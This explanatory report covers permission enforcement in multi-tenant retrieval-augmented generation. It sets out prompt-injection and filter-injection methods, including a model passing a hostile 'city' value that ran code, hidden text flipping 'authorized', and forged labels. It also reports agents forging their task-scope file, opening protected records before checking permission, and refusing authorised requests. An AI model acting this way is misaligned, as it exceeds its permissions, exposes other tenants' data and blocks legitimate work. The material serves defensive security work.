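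Vulners' *CVE-2026-10105 agno 2.6.5 SQL Injection via ClickHouse delete_by_metadata()* reports another case in agno, a library for building agents. Attackers could inject SQL through both the names and the values passed to the library's function for deleting documents by metadata. If Ana's application used such a function to remove old policies, a hostile value could delete firm B's files without showing them to Ana.

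### When the value comes from a model

All these attacks need untrusted input to reach the filter. Spring says CVE-2026-40967 affects only applications that pass "user-supplied input" as a filter expression, and according to OSV, attackers cannot reach the LangChain4j flaw if developers hard-code the field names. If Ana's application took the tenant and audience from her login and let nobody choose the year, an attacker could not insert the OR.

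Developers may not think of a filter value as "user-supplied" when a model writes it. The user types a question, the model extracts a year or a company name, and the program receives this as the model's output. But the user can tell the model what to extract, and in an agent that searches more than once, the author of a retrieved document can too. The model's output carries the same risk as web form input if it can contain free text and the program puts it into a filter without escaping or checking it. If the program accepts only an integer or an item from a closed list, a manipulated model can still choose the wrong year, but it can't add an OR condition to the filter.

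The LangChain4j advisory gives filters generated by a language model as an example of how hostile field names could reach the database. It does not report an attack that used this route.

Microsoft (2026) demonstrated a value breaking out of a filter in Semantic Kernel, its own library for building agents. Its researchers built a hotel finder in which the model supplied a city to a search tool. The library pasted the city into a filter and ran that filter as Python code. The researchers typed a prompt that made the model call the tool with a "city" containing a closing quotation mark followed by code. That code opened the calculator on the machine running the agent.

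Semantic Kernel already rejected filter code containing any name on a list of forbidden ones, but the researchers reached the operating system through names that weren't on the list. The fix in version 1.39.4 mainly lists what a filter may contain, such as comparisons, logical operators and certain functions. Microsoft advises more generally that any "tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input."

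The demonstration used a local model and a prompt typed directly to the agent. It proves that a model can pass a hostile value into a filter, but gives little evidence of how often other models would do so, or whether a hidden instruction in a document would work as well. The researchers also used the flaw to run code, which is more serious than widening a search but different from reading another tenant's documents.

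None of these cases involves a documented real attack through a model's output. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Semantic Kernel flaw (GCVE, 2026) or Spring AI's MariaDB flaw (GCVE, 2026). But CISA assessed the MariaDB flaw on the day it entered the public record, so the assessment doesn't cover later attacks. No published test here covers the whole attack, from manipulating a model to retrieving another tenant's chunks, but each half has worked separately. Microsoft got a model to pass on a value that broke out of a filter, and such values exposed other people's data in the Spring AI and LangGraph examples.

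## Labels that a document can change at ingestion

A filter with the right firm and properly escaped values can still return the wrong chunk if the chunk's label is wrong. Suppose firm A has a model read each new document and assign its `audience`, and the model labels the managers' pay review in chunk 3 as "staff". When Ana asks about the 2026 leave policy, the correct filter (firm A, staff, 2026) now returns chunks 2, 3 and 6, and the pay review enters her prompt.

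### Where labels come from

| Origin of the label | Who decides it | Can text or data inside the file change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the source system | the file's owner or an administrator | no |
| Upload folder | whoever uploads the file | no |
| File properties, such as author and date | whoever last edited the file | yes |
| A model that reads the text | the model | yes |

A supplier can't change a label taken from the upload folder by rewording a letter. File properties are less reliable because they are stored in the file itself. Li (2026) explains in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that a Word document is a ZIP archive containing both its text and its metadata. The supplier could enter firm A's personnel department as the author before sending the letter.

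### Who gains from a wrong label

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | the model labels the pay review "staff" | Ana can read it |
| Too restrictive | the model labels the leave policy "managers" | Ana can't find it |
| False source or date | the model labels the supplier's letter as a personnel document | the letter passes a filter meant for official policies |

Disclosure is the most serious effect, but an outside attacker rarely writes the confidential document. The manager who wrote the pay review could just email it to Ana, and the supplier who might want to read it can't add text to it. The risk is higher when a confidential file quotes outsiders. If someone at firm B pastes an adviser's email into the merger plan and the application gives the whole file one label, a sentence in the email could affect that label. The adviser would still need an account, or help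 from someone who has one, to read the plan.

Outsiders have more to gain from the labels on their own documents. A supplier that has to announce a price rise in writing might want to keep the staff who place orders from finding the letter. Another might want its letter to pass as firm A's own policy. If the model also assigns `tenant`, hidden text in the letter could get the model to label it as firm B's, so that the instructions in the letter reach firm B's users.

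Some people hide text in documents they are required to submit. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, reports a Brazilian labour case from May 2026 in which two lawyers put white text on a white background in a court petition. The alert describes their sanction as the first reported court sanction for prompt injection in litigation.

### Access labels without an attacker

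In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested access labels written by models. They labeled 105 synthetic clinic documents by hand, then had models label the same documents. Each label included a sensitivity tier, such as "financial", and a list of the roles allowed to read the document. A fixed program used the labels to decide whether each of 24 people could read each document, which gave 2,520 decisions. With the hand-written labels, the program allowed access in 259 cases and denied it in 2,261.

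The seven model configurations gave the right tier to 78 to 86% of documents but the right list of readers to only 23 to 80%. Depending on the configuration, these labels caused the program to wrongly release 9 to 64 documents and wrongly refuse 26 to 100 requests. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on tiers but the least accurate on reader lists. It caused the fewest wrongful releases, 9, but also the most wrongful refusals, 100, which were 39% of all legitimate requests.

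A document's contents can usually be identified from its text, but the text is poor evidence of who may read it. The pay review lists salaries, for example, but firm A decides whether staff representatives may see such reviews. Thornton and colleagues traced every wrongful release to the list of readers. Their program also required a relationship between the reader and the person the record was about, which blocked some of the errors. Ana's filter has no second condition, so a wrong `audience` value is enough to release a document to the wrong reader.

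Each model's labels also varied between runs. When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57 across runs. A majority vote over five runs of Claude Sonnet 5 led to 66 wrongful releases, more than any single run. One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but this can't explain the variation between runs.

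Models do better when they only have to name the type of content. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, trained a model to sort documents into seven categories, including medical, financial and confidential. The model correctly classified 95% of 1,000 synthetic documents. A set of 48 fixed search patterns found none of the 100 confidential ones, so replacing the model with simple rules would not solve the problem. But the system reads only the first 6,000 characters of a text file, so a confidential salary appendix that started after that point in a handbook would not affect the label.

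Neither study planted text to change a label. Thornton and colleagues assumed that everyone acted in good faith, and they left adversarial testing to future work.

### Planted text and confidence checks

The best evidence on planted text comes from classifiers with less sensitive tasks. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, had models sort news articles into four topics and film reviews into positive and negative. They added a note to each text, giving a false label and stating that editors had already verified it. A stronger version, the "certain note", added a statement that the label was certain and a request for full probability.

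They then tested a common safeguard that sends uncertain answers to a person. It raises an alarm when

1 − p > τ

where p is the probability the model gives its chosen label. The threshold τ comes from clean articles. With 100 of them and a target of 5% false alarms, it is the 96th lowest value of 1 − p.

These results cover 400 news articles, except the few that the model already gave the attacker's label. The first three are general language models, and the other two are decision models, which only choose from a list of options.

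| Model | Plain note changed the label | Changes the check missed | Certain note changed the label | Changes the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 27 of 40 | 16% | 59% |

In a separate test on news, a randomly chosen manipulated answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time. Still, the models' confidence is close to 100% on most clean articles, so a check with few false alarms can catch only answers with unusually low confidence. One manipulated answer had a probability of 73% and passed because the cutoff was between 62 and 72%. The certain note then raised the models' confidence, even though the attacker did not know the threshold or query the model.

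Asking a second language model didn't help, because it gave the same false label in 99 to 100% of the cases where the certain note had worked on the first. A short warning not to follow instructions in the article fully protected Microsoft-Decision-1, but the certain note still worked 99 to 100% of the time on the three language models. Marking the article's start and end, and stating in the system message that everything between the marks was data, cut that rate to 1 to 3%. When the same rules came after the question instead of in the system message, the note still worked on 33% of articles with GPT-6 Luna, and a forged end mark raised this to 89%.

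Developers could also rename the labels so that an attacker doesn't know which word to plant. Li and Shan (2025) tested this in *Semantics as a Shield*, using nine model configurations on film reviews under attack. New labels with a similar meaning outperformed the originals in only three configurations.

These results apply to access labels only by analogy, and access labels may be harder to protect. A news article rarely needs to state its own category, but a line such as "Distribution: all staff" is ordinary in a company document, and a labelling model should take it into account. A false line like this contains no instruction, so a rule against following instructions in the document wouldn't cover it.

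### Text that people and models see differently

A person who checks a document before it enters the store may not see the text that influences its label. Li examined ten programs that extract text from Office files and found 19 places where at least one of them read text that a person wouldn't normally see. In 12 other places, at least one program dropped text that a person would see. Hidden text occurred in 7% of 1,000 real Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations, so rejecting every file that has either would block many harmless ones.

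A document can get the wrong label without an attacker if the extraction program drops some of its text. Footers appeared in 56% of the Word documents, and two of the extraction programs omit them. If firm A prints "Managers only" in the footer of its pay reviews, either program would leave that marking out of the text it passes to the model.

Attackers can also exploit the difference. In one of Li's tests, a hidden "un" was placed before the visible word "authorized", and the program joined the two. Eight assistants and coding agents accepted the reversed meaning in 61% of trials. The same trick could make a labelling model read "restricted" as "unrestricted", although Li did not test labels.

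Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs for *CrackedPDFs* and hid instructions in 9,774 of them, using methods such as white text, tiny fonts or positions outside the page. They tested detectors on 2,919 files. PromptGuard, which examined only the extracted text, found 25% of the hidden instructions. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure found 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. An application should therefore inspect the file before extracting its text, because extraction discards the evidence that a reader couldn't see the words.

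The high score applies to synthetic one-page files whose hiding methods the detector had mostly seen in training. When the detector was trained without files that spelled instructions with the first letters of lines or words, and then tested on them, it ranked the hostile file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time. The benchmark measures detection, and no model in it assigned a label.

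### False descriptions that affect the search

MM-MEPA, the attack on image search in *Hidden in the Metadata*, concerns descriptive metadata. The attacker leaves a picture unchanged and writes a new caption t for it that solves

maximise similarity(question, t), subject to similarity(image, t) ≥ τ

where τ is now the lowest acceptable match between caption and picture. A language model writes many candidate captions containing a false claim, and the attacker keeps the one closest to the target question that still fits the picture.

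The researchers added one false caption per question and tested four search models with two answering models. The false claim appeared in the answer for 37 to 92% of questions on one dataset and 24 to 67% on the other. The 92% figure came from a search model that, without an attack, found the right picture for only 15% of that dataset's questions. Rewording the questions barely reduced the success rates. The false captions fitted the pictures about as well as the real captions did.

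The attack changes no permissions. It most resembles the false-source error, in which an outsider wants their document to be found and believed. It also suggests that checking whether a label fits its document has a weakness, since an author who controls both can make them match.

### Keeping labels out of the author's control

The most direct protection is to take access labels only from the source system, where a file's text can't change them. A model can still suggest topics or keywords for relevance filters. But copying permissions also copies any errors in them. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI applications before release, commonly finds incorrect permissions in the source system. It also finds that applications often read the source through an account with very broad access and then fail to reproduce each user's restrictions in the index.

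Ownership fields such as `tenant` should be set from the connection through which a document arrives and should not be editable afterwards. Arceo and Narsing's leak-free result depended on ownership labels staying fixed. The supplier's letter would arrive through firm A's mailbox, so it would receive `tenant = "A"` and `source = "external"` regardless of any labels in the letter itself. The application can also store the date of receipt separately from the date in the file. NVIDIA suggests making external emails a separate data source, or letting users choose to search only their own organisation's documents. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* also recommends limiting who can add data to the store and in what format. A list of permitted label values helps catch malformed labels, but it does not catch a permitted value such as "staff" when it is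 wrong for the document.

If a firm doubts its source permissions, it can let a model tighten a label but never loosen it:

readers(final) = readers(source) ∩ readers(model)

As with filters joined by AND, the model can only narrow the result. If the source allows only managers to read chunk 3 and the model adds staff, the final label still allows only managers. With the handwritten labels as the source, this rule would have prevented all the wrongful releases of the clinic's documents but none of the wrongful refusals. Hidden text could also still make a document disappear. Having a person review disagreements between the source and the model, instead of hiding the document automatically, would reduce both problems but would take staff time.

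Restrictions also accumulate when a model combines documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet reliably track which input influenced which part of a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. A summary of the leave policy and the managers-only pay review would be restricted to managers, even if it mentioned only leave. As more documents go into such summaries, fewer people can read them.

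Copied labels also go out of date. Suppose someone shares the pay review with all staff by mistake on Monday, and the index copies this permission overnight. A manager corrects the mistake on Tuesday morning, but Ana can still retrieve the review until the next update. NVIDIA lists such delays among the common causes of exposed data. More frequent updates shorten the exposure, and checking the source's current permissions at query time can avoid it. An update job must also check for changed permissions, because a job that reprocesses only files with new text would miss the manager's correction. It must then relabel every chunk of the file and any stored summaries made from it.

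## Relying on the model to respect permissions

A filter can apply a rule only if the labels express it. Suppose firm A lets its staff ask how it sets pay but not what a named colleague earns, and the pay review in chunk 3 covers both. The label `audience = "managers"` applies to the whole chunk, so Ana gets everything in it or nothing. A language model could read the chunk and tell her only how the firm sets pay. Behavioural controls work this way, leaving the stored data unchanged and relying on a model to refuse, leave things out or raise an alarm.

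### The case for behavioural controls

Permission often depends on circumstances that no document label records. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of office agents, includes rules that depend on whether a customer has consented, whether someone's claim to act for another person is valid, or which of two instructions takes precedence. These facts are kept in separate business records and can change from one day to the next. A filter also has no effect after retrieval. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PERMIT* that conventional access control determines whether a model can see information but not what the model does with it.

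Recent models also resist many attacks. In the hotel experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 tiers refused every injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could send at most 150 queries.

Behavioural controls are also easy to add. A statement of the user's role takes a few lines of text, and a detector can be placed between the search and the prompt. Neither requires relabelling documents or rebuilding the index.

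Ordinary code can enforce some rules that seem to need a model. Suppose Ana and Ben share a conversation, and the application should reveal only what both may read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking every participant's permissions before any content reaches the model. Here, that means intersecting the sets of chunks the two may read, {1, 2, 6} and all six. Firm A could also split chunk 3 into a part on method and a part on salaries. But someone has to foresee each such rule. Otherwise, the firm must choose between a model's judgement and a less precise filter.

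### Stating the user's role in the prompt

The simplest behavioural control is a sentence in the prompt such as "The user is on the staff of firm A and may not see managers' documents." The benchmark *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tests this arrangement with prompts that contain the disclosure rules, the record of the employee in question and the records of five others. Because the restricted text is already in the prompt, only the model's behaviour keeps it from the user.

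Sun and colleagues tested role statements on about 16,000 healthcare documents, with four job roles and four permission levels for each. Without any rules, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, disclosed restricted information in 97% of tests. With the rules in the system prompt, Llama still did so in 9% and Qwen in 42%. Qwen also became worse at giving permitted information, with its F1 score falling from 0.77 to 0.54.

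Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, studied questions to databases. Each user u has a list of permitted tables, T(u), and of permitted columns in each table, C(u, t). A query y complies if

tables(y) ⊆ T(u), and columns(y, t) ⊆ C(u, t) for every table t in y

With the policy in the prompt but no worked examples, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the forbidden questions in one dataset. Having the model write the SQL first, then using a second call to check it against the policy, raised the figure to 86%. Long policies made the checks less reliable. On another dataset, the F1 score for refusals under this two-step method fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

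GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But an ordinary program produced the correct answers by comparing each query with the policy. Code could therefore have enforced these policies without a model, and a model's judgement adds little when a rule is this exact.

A low leak rate can also be misleading. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory assistants withhold their owner's protected facts from other people when the prompt doesn't give an access rule for each fact. The assistants did not leak the fact in 4,202 of 5,475 cases, but only 0.7% of those were refusals on policy grounds. In 71.5%, the assistant answered that it didn't know. An assistant with better search might find more of the facts and leak them.

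### How current models apply organisational rules

Zhao and Lin's benchmark covers models from late 2026. Each of its 100 main tasks has two versions, and the request is almost always identical in both. The business records show that the request is authorised in one version but not in the other, so the agent has to check them. The agent passes if it completes the authorised work and breaks no rule in either version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 59.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. The other nine configurations scored between 10.3% and 54.0%.

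The two leading models failed in opposite ways. Astra refused or deferred 32% of authorised requests. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised payment, but in 34% of the unauthorised versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Across all models, these early reads made up 78% of the violations in unauthorised versions.

For document retrieval, the early read is the more serious fault. If an agent fetched the pay review and then declined to discuss it with Ana, chunk 3 would already be in her session, and a later question or hidden instruction might lead the agent to reveal it. Reach(Ana) therefore includes everything that enters a prompt or tool result, not only what appears in the answer.

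Zhao and Lin also found that a short checklist improved compliance. On 12 separate tasks with protected records, four models had pass rates between 31% and 86% without the checklist and between 97% and 100% with it. The checklist was about sixty words long and named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions held. The models could apply the rules well once they knew which ones mattered. But whoever writes the checklist has to know that in advance, and with so few tasks, only the weakest model's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

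Zhao and Lin deliberately made the main tasks hard, using trial runs to decide which to keep, so the scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary office work. The benchmark contains no injections and treats the business records as trustworthy. Zhao and Lin conclude that business systems have to enforce authorisation themselves even when those records contain no hostile text.

### Building permissions into the model

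Developers can also train a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. After Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way, it reached an F1 score of 0.93 for refusals on held-out questions from the dataset family used in training, but only 0.66 on the other dataset, which had longer policies and unfamiliar databases. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compared models trained only to classify requests with models trained to write the answer as well. The answer-writing models were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, mostly because they refused more legitimate requests.

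Sun and colleagues' method, also called Permit, changes the model's internal calculations without retraining the model itself. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The researchers found that stating a different permission level shifted h mainly along a few directions. In Qwen, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts. Permit learns a set of such directions, stored as the rows of a matrix R, and adjusts h only along them:

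h′ = h + α Rᵀ(W_k R h + b_k − R h)

Here k is the user's permission level, W_k and b_k are values learned for that level, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The table shows how often restricted information leaked in Sun and colleagues' tests:

| Control | Llama | Qwen | Llama, with injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | not reported |
| rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
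| Permit | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Permit achieved this with almost no loss of permitted information on Llama, and it took at most 0.14 seconds longer per answer than putting rules in the prompt.

A rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same text input as the attack, which is why claiming a false identity could defeat the text-to-SQL restrictions. Permit partly avoids this problem because the application supplies k separately, so typing "pretend I'm an administrator" doesn't change it. The hostile text still affects h, however, and the injections raised Llama's leak rate from zero to 1%.

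Those injections were prepared prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or play a privileged user. Sun and colleagues warn that stronger attackers who adapt to the method may get past it, and they present Permit as a supplement to existing access controls. Permit also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models offered only through an API.

### Detectors

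A detector checks the user's question or the retrieved text for hostile instructions, and the application blocks or reviews whatever the detector flags. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built a detector called nokast-secureRAG, which analyzes the question and the retrieved text together. A detector given only a single sentence can't always classify it correctly, because "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in a news article.

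Rai generated training examples with one large model, had a second model label them independently, and kept those on which the two agreed. The resulting detector did much better than five alternatives, including its own untrained base model and these four:

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
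| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| fixed text patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |

In a separate test, the same sentence appeared once in a harmless setting and once in a hostile one. Rai's detector classified both correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

The training and test examples came from the same generator. On an outside set of 300 passages containing false facts, the detector flagged only two. Rai attributes this to the detector looking for instructions that conflict with the question, while the passages contain no instructions. But the supplier's letter may not need an instruction, since in the earlier example it sent Ana's agent to firm B's files by claiming that the delivery terms were there. The design also assumes that the user's question is harmless, so it isn't meant to stop Ana from typing an attack herself.

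*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the injections two production detectors missed were about as effective as those they caught. When run against two undefended models, the missed attacks succeeded 39 to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37 to 46%. The detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

Filters that judge confidentiality by meaning can fail on ordinary wording too. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a company filter whose recall dropped to 74% when questions left out the project's name. If Ana asked about "the deal planned for spring" instead of the merger, such a filter might let the question through even if she wasn't trying to evade it.

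### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompt-based defences that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. They succeeded over 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. Some of these attackers had advantages such as seeing the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which Ana or a supplier would not normally see.

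Google DeepMind had a similar result when it trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in data (Shi, Lin et al., 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). Attacks prepared against the previous version succeeded 92% of the time on that version and 18% on the new one. But when the researchers adapted their attacks to the new version, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one calendar scenario. Adding a warning at the end of the prompt not to expose private information reduced this to 6.2%, but the warning could also block users who wanted to share such information.

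Some newer defences resist attacks better. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that its guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks even when the attacking model had the exact list of permitted purposes, and over 90% otherwise. However, the attacking models often refused to write hostile prompts, so a determined person might succeed more often. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical question answering against an attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times. The defence cut the attacker's success rate from 54–84% to 27–35%.

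Current models still become less resistant as attackers make more attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's 87% resistance rate applies to attackers with up to 150 queries. At the highest query limit in the same tests, the rate fell to 66%.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Suppose a behavioural control fails on 1 in 1,000 hostile requests, which would be an excellent result by the standards of these studies. If the application receives n hostile requests and each fails to be stopped with probability p, the expected number of failures is

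n × p = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

With the measured rates, the same 10,000 requests would give:

| Control | Failure rate in the test | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| assumed control | 0.1% | 10 |
| nokast-secureRAG | 0.6% | about 60 |
| Permit on Llama, with injections | 1.0% | 100 |
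| rules in the prompt on Llama, with injections | 14.0% | 1,400 |

The detector's failures are missed injections, which may not lead to leaks, while the last two rows count actual leaks. Rai's test contained 311 hostile examples, so even for attacks of the same kind, the detector's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.3%, or 20 to 230 misses per 10,000 attacks.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, on which a protective instruction had no detectable effect. An attacker who knew the best type of attack succeeded about half the time per attempt, which came to over 99% within ten attempts. Resending the same prompt lowered the ten-attempt figure to about 94%, because a text that fails once is more likely to fail again. Likewise, an attacker who finds a text that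 works can probably reuse it, in which case the average failure rate understates the danger.

More testing provides only limited assurance. After N trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/N. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the trials. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about their field, where the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break a defence has failed.

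### Code fails too

Defenders of behavioural controls can rightly reply that every layer can fail, including code. Spring AI's connectors needed five rounds of fixes for filter flaws in 2026, and even a perfect filter will release the pay review if someone mislabels it "staff". A fault in code can also be worse than a model's lapse, because it may expose every tenant on every request until someone notices. It would therefore be wrong to compare a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 with code assumed never to fail.

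The two differ in how a developer can find and remove the fault. A reviewer can read `tenant = "A"`, trace the value back to Ana's login and check that no other route supplies it. If the filter takes nothing from the prompt, it stays the same however Ana words her questions, so a developer can test it for each type of user instead of for every possible sentence, and an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing. Nobody can inspect a model's weights in this way to confirm that it will refuse every request for the merger plan.

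The reply is stronger as an argument for using several layers. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter reduced attack success from 73% to 41%, adding guardrails in the prompt reduced it to 23%, and the complete set of defences reduced it to 9%. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and 10% of those succeed against the model, only 0.1% get through. But this assumes that the two defences fail independently, and an adaptive attacker will look for text that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors. An access filter set by code avoids this weakness because text that manipulates the model can't change the filter.

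### Where behavioural control is enough

Relying on the model's behaviour is adequate for a relevance filter such as `year = 2026`, where ten failures in 10,000 requests would mean ten answers that might quote last year's leave policy. At the same failure rate, a tenant condition could allow ten disclosures of firm B's merger plan, and the first might do all the damage. Tenant and audience conditions therefore need a control that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour.

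Ben's task scope lies in between, because Ben may read both firms' files. An instruction to use only firm A's files may be enough if Ben reads the memo before anyone else does and can remove a stray reference to firm B. If the agent sends the memo itself, or if Ben has promised the firms to keep their work separate, code should restrict the session to firm A's files.

Rules about meaning are adequate as behavioural controls when they cover text the user is already allowed to read. For example, firm A could ask the model not to repeat the supplier's sales claims, because Ana can open the letter anyway. But to apply the rule about colleagues' pay, the application would have to put salaries Ana isn't allowed to see into her prompt, and the model would disclose them whenever it failed to follow the rule. If firm A can't accept that risk, it has to split the chunk or withhold all of it.

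Role statements and detectors are also useful behind a filter fixed by code, as long as they can only remove chunks or withhold answers. When they miss an attack, Ana's search still covers only {1, 2, 6}. The remaining drawback is false alarms. At the rate Rai measured, a firm that makes 1,000 harmless searches a day would have about 26 flagged.

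## Enforcing permissions outside the model

An access filter is only as reliable as the data that code uses to write it, so the code has to get Ana's employer and role from her login, by a route that no text in the prompt can change.

OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, takes the same approach in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. A summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), quotes the list's advice to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone does fool it. OWASP also warns that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". According to SC Media, an application should not rely only on hidden context, such as a system prompt, to control authorisation. An application whose only check is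 a statement of Ana's role in the prompt would not follow this advice.

The previous year's edition is more specific about document stores. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends "permission-aware vector and embedding stores" and strict partitioning between groups of users. Invicti reports that the entry's scope did not change in 2026, although it fell from eighth place to ninth. The ranking mostly reflects expert judgement, with three-quarters of the weight given to a vote among practitioners and the rest to recorded incidents.

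### From login to search

In a design of this kind, Ana's question about the 2026 leave policy goes through six steps:

1. Ana signs in through an identity provider, a service that manages user accounts. It issues a token, which is a short record of her firm and role with a digital signature.
2. Her application sends the token with the question but keeps it out of the prompt.
3. The server checks the signature. If anyone has changed the record, the signature no longer matches and the server refuses the request.
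4. The server reads Ana's firm and role from the token, and code writes the access filter `tenant = "A" AND audience = "staff"`.
5. The model reads the question and supplies the search text `leave policy` and the condition `year = 2026`.
6. Code joins the two filters with AND. The search returns chunks 2 and 6, and only these enter the prompt.

The model acts only at step 5, where it can narrow the result but can't widen it. Ben's token lists both firms, so a session for firm A needs a further limit:

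candidates = E(u) ∩ T ∩ M

Here E(u) is the user's entitlement, T is the task scope, and M is the set of chunks the model's filter allows. If Ben picks firm A from a menu, the server sets T to {1, 2, 3, 6}, so chunks 4 and 5 stay excluded whatever M is.

The agent must not be able to change T either. In the hotel experiment, some agents changed their scope by forging the unsigned file that held it. The full design by Baig and colleagues puts the scope in a signed token, which an agent can't forge without the identity provider's private key. But a token that lists both of Ben's firms protects only the entitlement. To protect the task scope too, the server has to store T or issue a narrower token for the session.

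Baig and colleagues sent their deployed server seven kinds of request with missing, altered, expired or unsigned credentials, and it rejected all of them. They did not create a valid token to test whether the server accepts one.

### Five invariants

Baig and colleagues describe their design through five invariants, properties that should hold whatever the model does:

| Invariant | Requirement | Failure it prevents |
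|---|---|---|
| Interface invariance | no tool argument selects a tenant | the model requests firm B's data |
| Context binding | the entitlement comes only from a verified token | a request header claims that Ana is Ben |
| Enforcement relocation | a layer below the tools adds the tenant condition | a developer forgets the condition in a new tool |
| Transitive scope closure | every tenant-owned table in a query carries the condition | a permitted row links to another tenant's record |
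| Egress minimisation | one function masks personal data in all results | a tool returns contact details that the user doesn't need |

Context binding depends on reading the token correctly. During development, the researchers found that their program recognised digits from any script and converted them to ordinary numbers. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits therefore gave access to the same tenant as the same name written with ordinary digits, although an administrator would have seen two different names. The corrected program accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

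Moving the tenant condition into one shared layer leaves developers a single place to check. Without that layer, if 30 tools each query 20 tables, developers could forget the condition in up to 600 places. Each omission would let a query read other tenants' rows without causing an error.

Egress minimisation limits what a user sees even in rows the user is allowed to read. The hotel system masks phone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year, but it leaves guests' names visible because front-desk staff need them. It identifies personal data by column name, which works for tables of guests but would be much weaker for a document store, where a phone number may appear anywhere in a chunk's text.

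The researchers ran 228 automated checks on their code, and 225 passed. In the other three, the system refused the bad input but returned an unexpected error code. They also tried to widen the filter with four hostile conditions, including one that added an OR and another tenant's ID, and received only the permitted tenant's rows each time. They argue that the invariants together confine a session to the user's entitlement, but do not present this as a machine-checked proof.

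### Enforcement in the database or in the application

The shared layer can be the database or a single module of the application. When the layer is a MySQL database, the application's account can read only views, which are stored queries that already contain the tenant condition. If a tool tries to query an underlying table directly, the database returns an error.

In the application version, every query is meant to go through one module. The module's database function accepts only query objects from a builder that always adds the tenant condition, so a developer who passes it handwritten SQL gets an error immediately. But the database account can still read everything, so code that opens its own connection can bypass the module.

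| Event | Enforcement in the database | Enforcement in one module |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the tenant condition | the view still applies it | the builder adds it, or the program stops with an error |
| Code goes around the protected route | the database refuses | the code can read every tenant's rows |
| Code changes the scope stored for the connection | impossible if the database makes this value read-only | possible |

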